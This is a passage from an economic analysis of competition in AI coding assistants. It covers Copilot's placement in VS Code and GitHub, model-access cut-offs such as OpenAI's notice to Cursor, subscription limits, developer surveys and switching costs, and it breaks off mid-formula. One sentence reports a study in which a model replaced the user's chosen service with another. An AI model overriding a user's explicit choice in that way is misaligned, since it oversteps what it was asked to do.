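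We can't tell how much the head start is worth from CFSL's response, which doesn't list the interfaces Copilot uses or how long each has been closed to others. Some important interfaces that began as proposals have since opened, so any published extension can now offer grey-text completions at the cursor or add its own participant to the chat panel. A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter to a rival, but a year without a good way to display an agent's edits might lose it many customers. Microsoft's documentation sets no deadline for opening a proposal.

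Microsoft (2026) says that companies such as Google and Anthropic can connect their AI products to its software through "the same extensibility points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses." The response doesn't mention VS Code, and the claim would be true of VS Code only if Copilot used no proposed interfaces. Microsoft sent its response on the same day as CFSL, so it doesn't answer CFSL's points directly.

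### Building a separate editor

A company that finds the extension API too limited can make its own editor from VS Code's source code, most of which Microsoft publishes under a licence that allows this. Cursor, an editor with a built-in assistant, started from that code. In its own editor, a company can switch on any proposed interface or write a new one.

Microsoft's terms allow people to use extensions from its Marketplace only with its own Visual Studio family of products, which includes VS Code. Editors such as Cursor rely instead on Open VSX, a separate catalogue where it is free to publish and download extensions, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX Registry Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Many extension makers publish in both. Microsoft's own extensions are harder to replace because Microsoft decides whether they can run in a rival's editor.

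The two restrictions matter more together than separately. Copilot has both the new interfaces and the Marketplace. A rival that makes an extension can reach everyone who uses VS Code but has to wait for new interfaces. If it makes an editor instead, it gets the interfaces but loses the Marketplace, and it has to persuade developers to change editors as well as assistants. It also has to maintain the editor, which adds to the fixed costs that make a company vulnerable in Whinston's model of tying.

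Agents offer a way around both restrictions. Unlike an assistant that suggests the next line, an agent that works alone for an hour mostly doesn't need to be inside the editor. Claude Code and Codex can run in a terminal, a window for typing commands, and edit the project's files directly. The developer can keep VS Code open beside them to read the results.

Rivals that do publish extensions also have to set up an organisation in Microsoft's Azure DevOps, which handles sign-in and hosting for the Marketplace, according to Visual Studio Code's *Publishing Extensions*. This is probably a minor chore. CFSL also wants to stop Microsoft from favouring Copilot in the Marketplace's search results, but it doesn't show that Microsoft does so.

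### Copilot's place on GitHub

Developers usually add code to a shared project through a pull request, a page where others can review a proposed change before accepting it. Agents increasingly open pull requests, so GitHub is a natural place to give an agent work and check the results.

The anonymous provider says that GitHub's pages for agents and pull requests appear to direct users to Copilot, even when they have connected Claude Code or another agent to the project. It does not say how often this happens or how many people follow the prompt. The provider also acknowledges that users can connect rival agents, so the complaint is about favourable placement, which is less serious than exclusion.

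GitHub has become more open to rival AI companies. In October 2024 it announced that Copilot users would be able to choose models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. A year later it said that coding agents from several companies, including those three, would become available through paid Copilot subscriptions. These changes give developers more choice of model, but a developer who uses Anthropic's Claude through Copilot still buys the subscription from GitHub, which sets the price and decides which agent to show first.

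Microsoft points out that GitHub supports the Model Context Protocol. That answers a complaint about whether rival agents can work with GitHub, but not one about which agent GitHub's buttons open.

Nobody has published figures on how much placement matters on GitHub. The nearest evidence is from Microsoft's office software. Use of a different Copilot product rose by 27% to 43% in four programs after a redesign, according to figures that CFSL quotes. Microsoft cautioned that these were short-term changes.

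### What Copilot learns from its users

Since 24 April 2026, according to the anonymous provider, GitHub has used records of people's work with Copilot to train Microsoft's AI models unless they opt out. The records include what users type, what Copilot answers, pieces of code and the surrounding context. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans for individuals. The provider doesn't list the Business and Enterprise plans for companies. If the rowing club's volunteer used the free plan and didn't opt out, parts of the club's code could be used for training.

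These records are valuable because, unlike finished code on a public site, they show how developers respond to an answer, such as whether they rewrite it or report that it failed. The anonymous provider complains that competitors don't seem to have equivalent access to the data.

Competitors can collect similar records from their own users, so Microsoft's advantage comes from the number of people who use Copilot. CFSL says Copilot had about 20 million users by July 2025 and 1.8 million paying subscribers in the 2024 financial year. If placing Copilot in VS Code and on GitHub brings in users, it also brings in training data, which could improve Copilot and attract more users. Neither response measures this effect, and Copilot's quality also depends on models that other companies train.

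GitHub may help Microsoft get training data in another way. CFSL cites a 2024 decision by Germany's competition authority, which recognised that owning GitHub gives Microsoft privileged and easier access to the public code stored there. Rivals can copy public code too, so Microsoft's advantage may mainly be lower cost and greater convenience.

### Free GitHub in a larger deal

CFSL says its members have recorded a consistent pattern of Microsoft's sales staff offering GitHub free or at a large discount in negotiations that also cover Azure and office software. It gives no prices and names no customers.

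Whether such an offer harms rivals depends on what the customer would pay without GitHub. Suppose a company is negotiating a £1 million contract for Azure and office software, and Microsoft includes GitHub, which normally costs £100,000, for free. A rival host would need to charge £60,000 to cover its costs. If the contract stays at £1 million when the company turns GitHub down, the company would have to value the rival at £60,000 more than GitHub to choose it. If Microsoft would instead take £100,000 off the contract, the company is in effect paying £100,000 for GitHub, and the rival can win by charging less. To tell these cases apart, the CMA would need Microsoft's offers to the same customer with and without GitHub.

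The CMA has some independent evidence that bundling affects the choice of editor. In *Appendix R*, part of the evidence from its cloud investigation, the reasons business customers gave for choosing Visual Studio included that it came with other Microsoft licences. They also mentioned their staff's skills, the range of features and how well it worked with Azure.

Google (2026), which sells a rival cloud and rival coding assistants, goes further, saying that Microsoft designed Visual Studio to favour Microsoft's frameworks and that this ties future applications to Windows and Azure. The customers' answers support part of this, since some chose Visual Studio because it suited those frameworks. But a customer already writing Windows software may simply want a good tool for it. Microsoft told the CMA that developers can also use Visual Studio to write software for other systems.

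Microsoft defends its packages by saying that some customers, especially small firms and public bodies, want a single supplier, and that others combine its products with rivals' products. None of the combinations it cites involves code hosting.

### An editor with over 70% of the market, or 30–40%

CFSL says VS Code has over 70% of the market for integrated development environments (IDEs), which are editors that include tools for building and testing software. The anonymous provider says the CMA found that VS Code had 30–40% in 2023. The two figures measure different things and cover different products, so they don't conflict.

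| Figure | Product | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 75.9% | VS Code | Stack Overflow respondents who said they used it |
| 30–40% | Visual Studio | Worldwide spending on IDEs in 2023 |
| 10–20% | Visual Studio | Worldwide spending on a wider group of programming tools, 2019–2023 |
| Under 33% | Visual Studio | Stack Overflow respondents in 2023 who said they regularly used it or would do so |

CFSL's figure, in the first row, is the share of people who use VS Code, not a share of the market, and many of them also use other editors. The anonymous provider wrongly applied the CMA's 30–40%, in the second row, to VS Code. The CMA's data covered revenue and left out free IDEs, so VS Code would add nothing to that figure however many people used it.

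An invented example shows how both figures could be true. Suppose that of ten developers, eight use VS Code, three each pay £100 a year for Visual Studio and six each pay £100 a year for other companies' editors. VS Code earns nothing, although 80% of the developers use it. Only 30% use Visual Studio, but £300 of the £900 the developers spend, or 33%, goes to it.

Stack Overflow's respondents choose whether to take its survey, so they may not be typical of developers, as the CMA noted when Microsoft cited the 2023 edition. The CMA's revenue figure probably understates Microsoft's position, because it counts some tools that can't fully replace an IDE and some that are no longer on sale. The CMA thought the figure could also understate it by leaving out free IDEs. Even so, Visual Studio was the largest product by revenue, with Nvidia's tools second at 10–20%.

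The survey is more useful for judging Microsoft's power to promote Copilot, because Microsoft can show Copilot to everyone who opens VS Code, whether or not they have paid for anything. But the survey doesn't measure how many of those people would find it hard to leave.

The CMA's interviews with business customers provide mixed evidence on that question. In the CMA's 2024 working paper, *Licensing practices*, most customers said they would be unlikely to leave Visual Studio or VS Code if the price of Visual Studio rose by 5%. Most also expected some cost in moving from Visual Studio to another IDE, such as retraining staff or reworking projects. In the later appendix, the CMA attributed both views only to "some" customers. Others expected little or no cost, and some saw editors as fairly interchangeable. The working paper treated VS Code as part of Microsoft's position and did not assess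 it separately. The question about a price rise also reveals little about VS Code, because it is free.

### Whether rivals are shut out

Foreclosure means that a company's conduct cuts its rivals off from customers or supplies they need to compete. The case that Microsoft does this is weakest in coding assistants themselves. Microsoft names Cursor among several "substantial and growing businesses" that compete with it directly. Claude Code and Codex don't need VS Code, and developers can use Copilot and a rival side by side.

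Rivals might have grown faster without the restrictions, so their growth doesn't show that the restrictions are harmless. Cursor grew with its own editor, so its success is weak evidence about what a company can achieve with an extension. A new company may not be able to afford to develop an editor. CFSL says Copilot owes its market position to an "unearned advantage" from its links with GitHub and VS Code, but it doesn't separate that advantage from the effects of Copilot's early launch, its price or the quality of its answers.

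The dates when proposed interfaces opened could be a better test. If rival extensions gained users soon after getting an interface that Copilot already had, and Copilot's growth slowed at the same time, the earlier restriction probably mattered. The comparison would work best across several interfaces that opened at different times, since a new model or a price cut could explain a single change. Microsoft should have much of the data, because it runs the Marketplace.

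Developers who change assistants may still keep their code on GitHub. CFSL argues that as AI writes more code, more of the work moves to reviewing, testing and releasing it, so the company that runs those stages gains power. It quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that GitHub is "becoming the control plane" for AI agents. Amplifying's February survey fits this argument, since Claude Code, a rival's agent, nearly always chose GitHub Actions to automate tests and releases.

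Code is easy to move off GitHub because Git, the free system GitHub is built on, normally gives each developer a full copy of a project and its history. Review comments, lists of known bugs and GitHub Actions scripts take more work to move. If the rowing club replaced Copilot with Claude Code, and Claude Code then set up the club's releases with GitHub Actions, the club would no longer use Microsoft's assistant but would depend more on GitHub.

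## How AI companies control access to their models and subscriptions

Cursor got round Microsoft's restrictions on extensions by making its own editor, but it still needed models from other companies. It offers its own models alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026). All three suppliers also sell coding agents that compete with Cursor. Such a supplier can refuse to sell its model to a rival, or make the model cheaper in its own agent than in the rival's, and either could amount to foreclosure.

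AI companies have restricted access to both their models and their subscriptions since 2025. They say they did so to protect their models from misuse or to save scarce computing power, and those reasons can be genuine even when the restrictions also hurt a competitor.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf, like Cursor, was an editor with a built-in agent, and many of its customers used Claude. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 family of models with less than five days' notice. He said the company had wanted to keep paying for full access.

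Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons at a conference that week. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers who would stay. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude by paying Anthropic directly through their own API keys (codes that identify which account to charge). Mohan did not say how many customers Windsurf lost.

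OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his staff, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Cognition then announced that Windsurf's customers had access to Claude again.

Claude's return to Windsurf within weeks suggests that the buyer's identity mattered more than a general shortage of computing power, which would have affected Windsurf whoever owned it. But Kaplan's two reasons are compatible, because a company that can't serve everyone might well start by turning away a customer that a competitor is about to buy.

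### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026. In June it agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) says the goal was a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. The two companies were already training a model together, and Cursor was offering Grok 4.5 by July, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. The purchase closed on 14 August.

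Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. Until then, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it already had, but it would not get new ones such as Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It gives two examples from Musk's other companies: Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. That admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

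OpenAI had no complaint about Cursor itself, which it had worked with for nearly four years. OpenAI said their contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It didn't say how long, but the limit may have been 90 days, because the proposed cut-off came exactly 90 days after the purchase closed. A deadline would help explain why OpenAI acted before SpaceX had misused Cursor's access, since it might have lost this right to cancel if it had waited for evidence of misuse.

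OpenAI also said that AI's growing capability gave it a new level of accountability for how people used Astra. Popular AI points out that these are all OpenAI's stated reasons, not independent findings about SpaceX. Two of the companies involved had also spent much of the year in court. A lawsuit against OpenAI by Musk, who co-founded the company and later left, failed in May.

*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research company IDC, describes the withdrawal as a competitive move. IDC argued that OpenAI was using access to its models to strengthen Codex, and that the market was moving towards closer integration of models with agent programs.

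Anthropic, which also competes with Cursor, responded differently. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said it would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic cut off Windsurf a year earlier, but it evidently doesn't cut off every rival that another model maker buys.

### What 5% of traffic means

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were still talking. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure".

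The figure doesn't show how many developers the cut-off would have affected. It could mean that one developer in twenty used only OpenAI's models and would have had a serious problem, or that every developer used them for one request in twenty and would have been slightly inconvenienced. Truell also had a reason to reassure customers, and he did not say whether "traffic" meant requests, tokens or something else.

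Cursor's own decisions may have affected the figure too. Its Auto setting chooses a model for the developer, and the cheapest or most prominent models it offers will probably get more use. If Cursor had been sending more work to Grok since its partnership with SpaceX began, OpenAI's share would have fallen without anyone deciding that OpenAI's models were worse. Figures from before and after the partnership for developers who chose a model themselves would be more informative.

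### What a developer's own key restores

OpenAI published a help page with three ways for developers to keep using its models in Cursor after the cut-off.

| Method | How the developer pays | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Own OpenAI API key | OpenAI's API prices | Chat and Agent on the developer's computer |
| Codex extension | ChatGPT subscription or API prices | A separate Codex panel |
| Another host, such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure | Through an account with that host | Chat and Agent on the developer's computer |

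An API key does not work with Cursor's autocomplete, Auto setting, cloud agents, scheduled automations or command-line program, or with the interfaces that let other software call Cursor. A developer who only chats with a model in the editor would hardly notice, but a team that gives Cursor's cloud agents work overnight could not use OpenAI's models for it.

Cursor blocks requests to its own Composer model and to Grok 4.5 while an OpenAI key is switched on, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*. Cursor runs those models on its own infrastructure, so it can't serve them through an OpenAI account. Developers have to turn the key off before going back to either model, whereas switching in a menu with every model would take only a click.

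The three methods also favour Codex. A ChatGPT subscription covers Codex, even inside Cursor, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's models in Cursor's own agent. Subscribers can therefore use Codex without paying extra, whereas staying with Cursor's agent means paying by the token. This gives them a reason to switch agents even if OpenAI keeps its models available in Cursor.

### After 12 November

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, so Cursor did not lose its existing models. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. That week, SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build, a name it had already used for another coding product.

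The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections around how people can use its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams made the agreement possible. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) describes the deal as a reversal of the August plan.

In practice, Cursor therefore kept its old models but faced a delay in getting new ones, of at most the 96 days between the notice and the new agreement. That could still matter to a coding company, because developers often change tools when a better model comes out. It probably mattered less to Cursor than to a smaller company, since Cursor also offered Claude, Gemini and its own models.

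The threat may also have affected companies outside the dispute. A start-up that makes an agent program could now lose access to other model makers' products if it sells itself to one of them, and that risk makes it worth less to the buyer. It also has more reason to train its own model, which would make it less dependent on suppliers but more like the vendors that developers worry about.

### Subscriptions that work in one agent program

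A difference in price can have much the same effect as cutting off access to a model, but it attracts less attention. Anthropic sells Claude through subscriptions, which have a fixed monthly price and a usage limit, and through its API, which charges for each token. Some outside agent programs, including OpenCode, once let people sign in with a Claude subscription and use Claude for the same fixed price as in Claude Code.

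In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking outside programs from using Claude through its subscriptions. The company's Thariq Shihipar said that these programs were imitating Claude Code and producing unusual traffic patterns. They also didn't send the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, which made it hard for Anthropic to help people who had reached a limit or lost their accounts. In April, the company told subscribers that they would have to pay separately to use Claude in products such as OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic hadn't designed its subscriptions for the way such programs use the model.

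Suppose a subscription costs £20 a month and works only in the vendor's own program, and a developer's work would cost £100 a month at API prices. The developer pays £20 to use the vendor's program and £100 to use a rival's, or £120 if they keep the subscription for other things. To justify switching, the rival's program would have to be worth at least £80 a month more to them. Someone whose work would cost £8 at API prices is better off paying by the token, so the restriction doesn't affect them. It affects the heaviest users, who are probably the customers an agent company most wants.

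The vendor may have a good reason for the difference, because a flat price works only if most people use much less than they are allowed to. Suppose 100 people each pay £20 a month. Ninety of them cost the vendor £10 each to serve and the other ten cost £80 each, so it spends £1,700 and makes £300. If ten of the light users start running outside programs day and night, and so also cost £80 each, the vendor spends £2,400 and loses £400.

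This explains a limit on heavy use better than a limit on other companies' programs. Someone can also leave Claude Code running all night, and a strict monthly allowance would cap the vendor's costs in any program. The choice of program does affect costs in one way, through prompt caching. When a request begins with the same text as the last one, the vendor can reuse some of its earlier computation. A program that keeps changing the start of its requests prevents this, so the same work costs more.

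If caching were the whole problem, Anthropic could accept subscriptions in any program that reused text as well as Claude Code does. It could also charge subscribers for the extra cost of using less efficient programs. A price gap much larger than that cost would suggest that Anthropic also wants people to use its own program. The gap would resemble the discounts in bundling theory, because developers could get the model cheaply only by also using Claude Code.

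### Buying the makers of developer tools

AI companies can also buy tools that developers use with any assistant. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it was buying Bun, the program for running JavaScript that Claude Code picked so often in Amplifying's survey. Claude Code runs on Bun, so Anthropic had a practical reason to keep it maintained. Bun had no revenue. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, said it would remain open source under the MIT licence, with the same team developing it in public.

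OpenAI has bought several such companies. In September 2025 it announced that it was buying Statsig, a feature-flag service, for $1.1 billion in shares, and said Statsig would continue to serve its customers independently. In March 2026 it announced deals to buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, and Astral, which makes uv, a tool that installs Python packages, and Ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes. OpenAI said it would continue to support both companies' open-source projects.

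These promises protect developers to different degrees. The MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the software, and if the owner later changes the licence, the new terms apply only to new versions. If Anthropic made Bun closed-source, other developers could continue from the last open version, though they would have to find people to maintain it. Statsig's customers have no equivalent protection, because they rely on a service that OpenAI runs. If OpenAI shut the service down or raised its price, they would have to move.

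An open licence also doesn't stop the owner from favouring its own products. Anthropic could prioritise bugs that affect Claude Code, or plan new features around what its agent needs. OpenAI could do the same with uv and Codex. Outside developers may benefit from these changes too, so a faster fix for Claude Code isn't evidence of harm. A feature that worked only with the owner's agent, or a long delay in accepting changes that rivals needed, would be better evidence.

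Cursor has changed more visibly since SpaceX bought it. It has a new name, which it shares with SpaceX's models, but it still offers competitors' models. Their availability is weak evidence of neutrality because SpaceX can still make its own model the default. The share of Auto requests that go to Grok would be better evidence if researchers could compare it with the models' prices and performance at the time.

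### Telling three motives apart

An AI company might restrict access to exclude a rival, to stop someone from copying or misusing its model, or to ration computing power. A simple calculation shows when exclusion would pay. Suppose OpenAI makes a profit of *m* on each developer who uses its models through Cursor's contract. If it ends that contract, a share *d* of those developers move to Codex, where it earns *M* on each. Another share *k* stay in Cursor and use their own API keys, which earns it *a* on each. The rest choose another company's model. OpenAI gains from the cut-off if

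*dM* + *ka* > *m*

Suppose *m* is £6, *M* is £15 and *a* is £8. If nobody could use their own key, at least 40% of the developers would have to move to Codex for OpenAI to gain. If 40% used their own keys, they would bring in £3.20 per original developer, and only about 19% would have to move. The alternatives on the help page would therefore have made the cut-off both easier for developers and less costly for OpenAI.

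These amounts are invented, and the calculation leaves out the longer-term benefit of weakening a competitor. The share of users who move is likely to be small when Claude and Gemini are on the same menu. Cursor could have measured that share by tracking users of OpenAI's models before and after they lost access, but because of the extension in November, no such test took place.

**Protection from copying.** A company trying to prevent copying would probably worry most about rivals collecting large volumes of its models' answers. It would also probably treat customers with similar safeguards alike, whether or not they sell coding agents. The December agreement fits this motive because it added controls on outputs. The plan to allow personal API keys fits less well, since Cursor's software would still have displayed OpenAI's answers. However, SpaceX would have received fewer answers, and contracts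 between OpenAI and individual developers would have covered them.

OpenAI also kept supplying Cursor while Cursor and SpaceX trained a model together. This doesn't show that OpenAI's concern about copying was an excuse, because OpenAI may have had no right to cancel before the purchase. Stronger evidence that the concern was real would be a record of suspicious requests from Cursor's account, or safeguards that OpenAI requested and SpaceX refused before the notice. If OpenAI restored access on much the same terms it had rejected in August, the agreement would look more like the result of bargaining.

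A company that is rationing scarce computing power would probably restrict the customers who use the most or pay the least, and ease the limits when new capacity arrives. It might also accept a higher price instead of refusing to sell. Mohan's statement that Windsurf wanted to pay for its full capacity is evidence against a shortage being the only reason, but he didn't say that Windsurf had offered more than the usual price. In Cursor's case, OpenAI didn't mention a shortage and invited the same developers to buy the same models directly.

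The case for rationing is strongest for Anthropic's subscription limits, since a heavy user can cost the company several times what they pay. Comparing the computation used per completed task in Claude Code and in outside programs would show how much of the price difference comes from cost. Anthropic has most of that data. Its internal forecasts should also show whether managers expected the limits to free computing power or to bring people back to Claude Code.

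## Surveys and usage data on whether developers follow assistants and can switch

Surveys, records of how people use coding agents, and counts of packages and projects provide evidence on whether developers accept an assistant's choices and how hard those choices are to undo. Most of this evidence concerns how carefully developers read code or which assistant they use, and much less concerns how they end up with a particular database or host.

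### Checking code before committing it

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers an October 2025 online survey of 1,149 people, mostly software engineers, who had used AI at work in the past year. Of those who responded to the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it," 48% agreed completely, 27% agreed somewhat and 14% disagreed. (Committing a change means saving it to the project's history.)

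Sonar reports this as only 48% always checking their code. But someone who agrees "somewhat" may check nearly everything, so the share who often commit code unread is probably well under half. Sonar sells code-checking software, which gives it a reason to prefer the more worrying reading. However, many respondents came from the company's own user community, according to Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, and they may check more than most developers.

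Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses. 14,304 respondents answered a question on how much they trusted the output of AI tools at work.

| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
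| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

As in earlier years, respondents chose to take part. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own site, blog and email list. Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use between 2025 and 2026, so comparisons between those years are rough. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells verified technical knowledge to companies that build AI.

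The most common answer depends on how easy the output is to verify. The rowing club's developer can verify a login page by logging in. It takes more work to find out whether the login service will still be cheap with ten times as many members, and the code will pass its tests either way. A developer could therefore check every line without comparing providers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, readers mostly approved of code in which the model had replaced the user's chosen service.

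Developers also limit what agents can do. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll of 1,100 people, in which 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. Requiring approval gives developers a chance to object to a new package. The poll doesn't show how often they object, or whether they know of an alternative when they do.

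### Which decisions people keep

People may overstate how careful they are, a problem that usage records avoid. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which language to write in and which commands to run.

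Anthropic doesn't say whether choosing a database counts as planning or execution. It could be part of planning the approach, or it could follow from a command that installs a package. If these choices follow the pattern of other planning decisions, users make most of them, but if they follow that of other execution decisions, Claude makes about four in five. The classifier may also miss choices that neither the user nor Claude discussed, which is how a default would usually be adopted. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing separate figures for decisions about outside services.

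The analysis leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, where users probably decide less. It also shows that users can be attentive even when the agent does a lot of the work. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. An expert may have chosen a database before writing the prompt. Anthropic's example of a novice's request contains only generic instructions, which would leave the agent more room to choose.

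In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), heavy users of coding agents were comfortable delegating much more of the decision-making than non-users said they would be. Experience with agents may have made heavy users more trusting, or people who like to delegate may use agents more.

Developers override some defaults. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 27% of the developers surveyed usually kept the default model in their coding tool, and 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task. But a model is easier to choose deliberately than a database, because the options are in a menu and a bad choice shows up quickly in the quality of the answers or in the usage limit. Only 9% of the developers said cost and usage limits did not affect how they used agents.

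Users may still rely on the assistant's advice for decisions they make themselves. In Sonar's survey, 74% of respondents said their team or company used AI to research technical solutions or explore APIs and libraries. Employers also often seem to choose GitHub Copilot for their staff, since only 17% of its users had it through a personal account, compared with 52% for ChatGPT. None of these survey questions asked who chose a project's most recent database or cloud service, or whether anyone had considered an alternative.

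### Packages and projects after agents spread

*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 72% of 12,794 new public projects on GitHub, compared with 26% of 127,670 older ones. Developers make most of their choices about databases and hosting when a project is new, so agents are often present in time to influence them. But the traces don't show whether an agent chose the tools.

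*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to free software when agents use it for people. Its main example is Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. Tailwind's weekly downloads have risen, while questions about it on Stack Overflow have fallen. Its creator says visits to its documentation are down about 40% since early 2023 and revenue is down close to 80%. Many maintainers of free software earn money or a reputation from people who read the documentation, report bugs and later buy something, but an agent can install the package without its user doing any of this.

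In Koren and colleagues' model, developers release a project only if enough people will engage with it directly. As more use goes through agents, fewer projects are worth releasing, and both variety and average quality fall. Agents also make software cheaper to write, which tends to raise variety and quality, but this gain is smaller than the loss when developers earn money from free software in the usual ways.

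This could harm developers even if no assistant favours its maker, because free tools are often the main alternative to a vendor's paid service. The model does not cover steering. Its users pick a package for its quality and fit, and only then decide whether to work with it directly or through an agent. The Tailwind figures do not separate the effect of agents from other reasons revenue might have fallen.

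Studies that try to identify causes have mostly measured something other than which tools developers choose. Koren and colleagues cite one that found ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months. It compared Stack Overflow with question sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies a similar method, called difference-in-differences, to open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Suppose that adopters go from 100 changes a month to 150, while similar projects without Cursor go from 100 to 120. The estimated effect of Cursor is then 30 extra changes a month, assuming both groups would otherwise have grown equally. The paper found that adopters worked faster at first, but their code became more complex.

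Increases can look much larger in figures without a comparison group. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that four projects made 151 commits in the months before they adopted an agent called OpenHands and 752 in the months after, a fivefold rise. The paper warns against treating its before-and-after tables as measures of the agents' effect. People may well adopt an agent just when they are about to do a lot of work.

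*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) bears more directly on tool choice. It compares the number of libraries new to each developer in each quarter with how much of that developer's code AI wrote. It controls for lasting differences between developers and for changes that affected everyone in the same quarter, but a new project could still lead someone both to use more AI and to try more libraries. The counts also don't show who owns the libraries.

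Model updates might offer a better test of whether developers follow an agent's choices. In Amplifying's February survey, Claude Code switched from the database library Prisma to Drizzle between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If developers usually accept such picks, Drizzle's share of new projects with traces of Claude Code should have risen soon after Opus 4.6 came out, and by much more than its share of new projects that used other agents. The first version of each project's package list would measure this better than download counts, because automated systems install the same package repeatedly.

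### Changing assistants

Developers change assistants quickly. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, weighted by region, programming language and other characteristics to represent developers worldwide. JetBrains makes code editors and sells a coding agent, so it competes with most of the products in the table.

| Assistant | Used at work, January 2026 | Used at work, May–July 2026 |
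|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |

GitHub Copilot's share fell from 29% to 21% in a year, despite its integration into VS Code and GitHub. Cursor's fall is equivalent to losing a third of its users in about five months, before OpenAI threatened to cut it off. Some of the change may come from the method, because the January figures are from a separate poll that JetBrains (2026) published in April, but a difference in samples could hardly explain the doubling of Claude Code's share.

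Many people also use several assistants. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Claude Code had a 66% share among coding agents and Copilot had 59%. If both figures describe the same group of people, at least 25% of them used both. Sonar found that the average team had used four AI tools in the past year, though some teams may have dropped one before starting another.

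Copilot's share is much higher in Stack Overflow's survey than in JetBrains', probably because JetBrains counted all professional developers, including those who use no agent. Neither survey shows most developers using the same assistant and no other.

Open conventions make it easier to switch assistants. A project's AGENTS.md file is ordinary text stored with the code, so instructions such as "use PostgreSQL" stay with the project. Connectors written for the Model Context Protocol carry over too. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined 33,319 GitHub repositories related to the protocol. The Agent Client Protocol links agents to editors. JetBrains says its users can add dozens of agents to its editors this way, so they can change agents without learning a new editor.

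| What the developer has now | After a change of assistant |
|---|---|
| Code and its history | Unchanged |
| AGENTS.md | Still usable, perhaps under another file name |
| MCP connectors | Still usable, but the developer has to add them and sign in again |
| Plug-ins made for one agent program | Need a replacement |
| Memory, the notes an assistant keeps about earlier work | Often stays with the old assistant |
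| Permissions to run commands without asking | Need setting up again |
| Subscription discounts | End with the subscription |

A single developer could probably deal with most of this in an afternoon. A company with hundreds of developers may need a new contract and a security review, and its staff will have built up more plug-ins and notes.

Portable connectors don't make an application any less dependent on its provider, and may make it more dependent. If the club's developer switches assistants and keeps the connector for the club's database, the new assistant can use that database right away.

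### Moving the application

Agents could weaken lock-in by making it cheaper to rewrite an application for another provider. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) study a related decision, whether to replace purchased software with software built using agents. They list the costs of writing, verifying, hosting and maintaining the new software, migrating to it and dealing with failures. Agents may cut the cost of writing code, but Malo and colleagues leave open whether they also cut the costs of verification, maintenance and failure.

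The same separation helps with a move between clouds. Let *C* be the cost of rewriting the code and *O* the cost of everything else, including setting up the new services, copying the data, testing and the risk of an interruption. If agents reduce the cost of rewriting by a share *a*, a customer who would save *g* pounds a month for *T* months gains by leaving when

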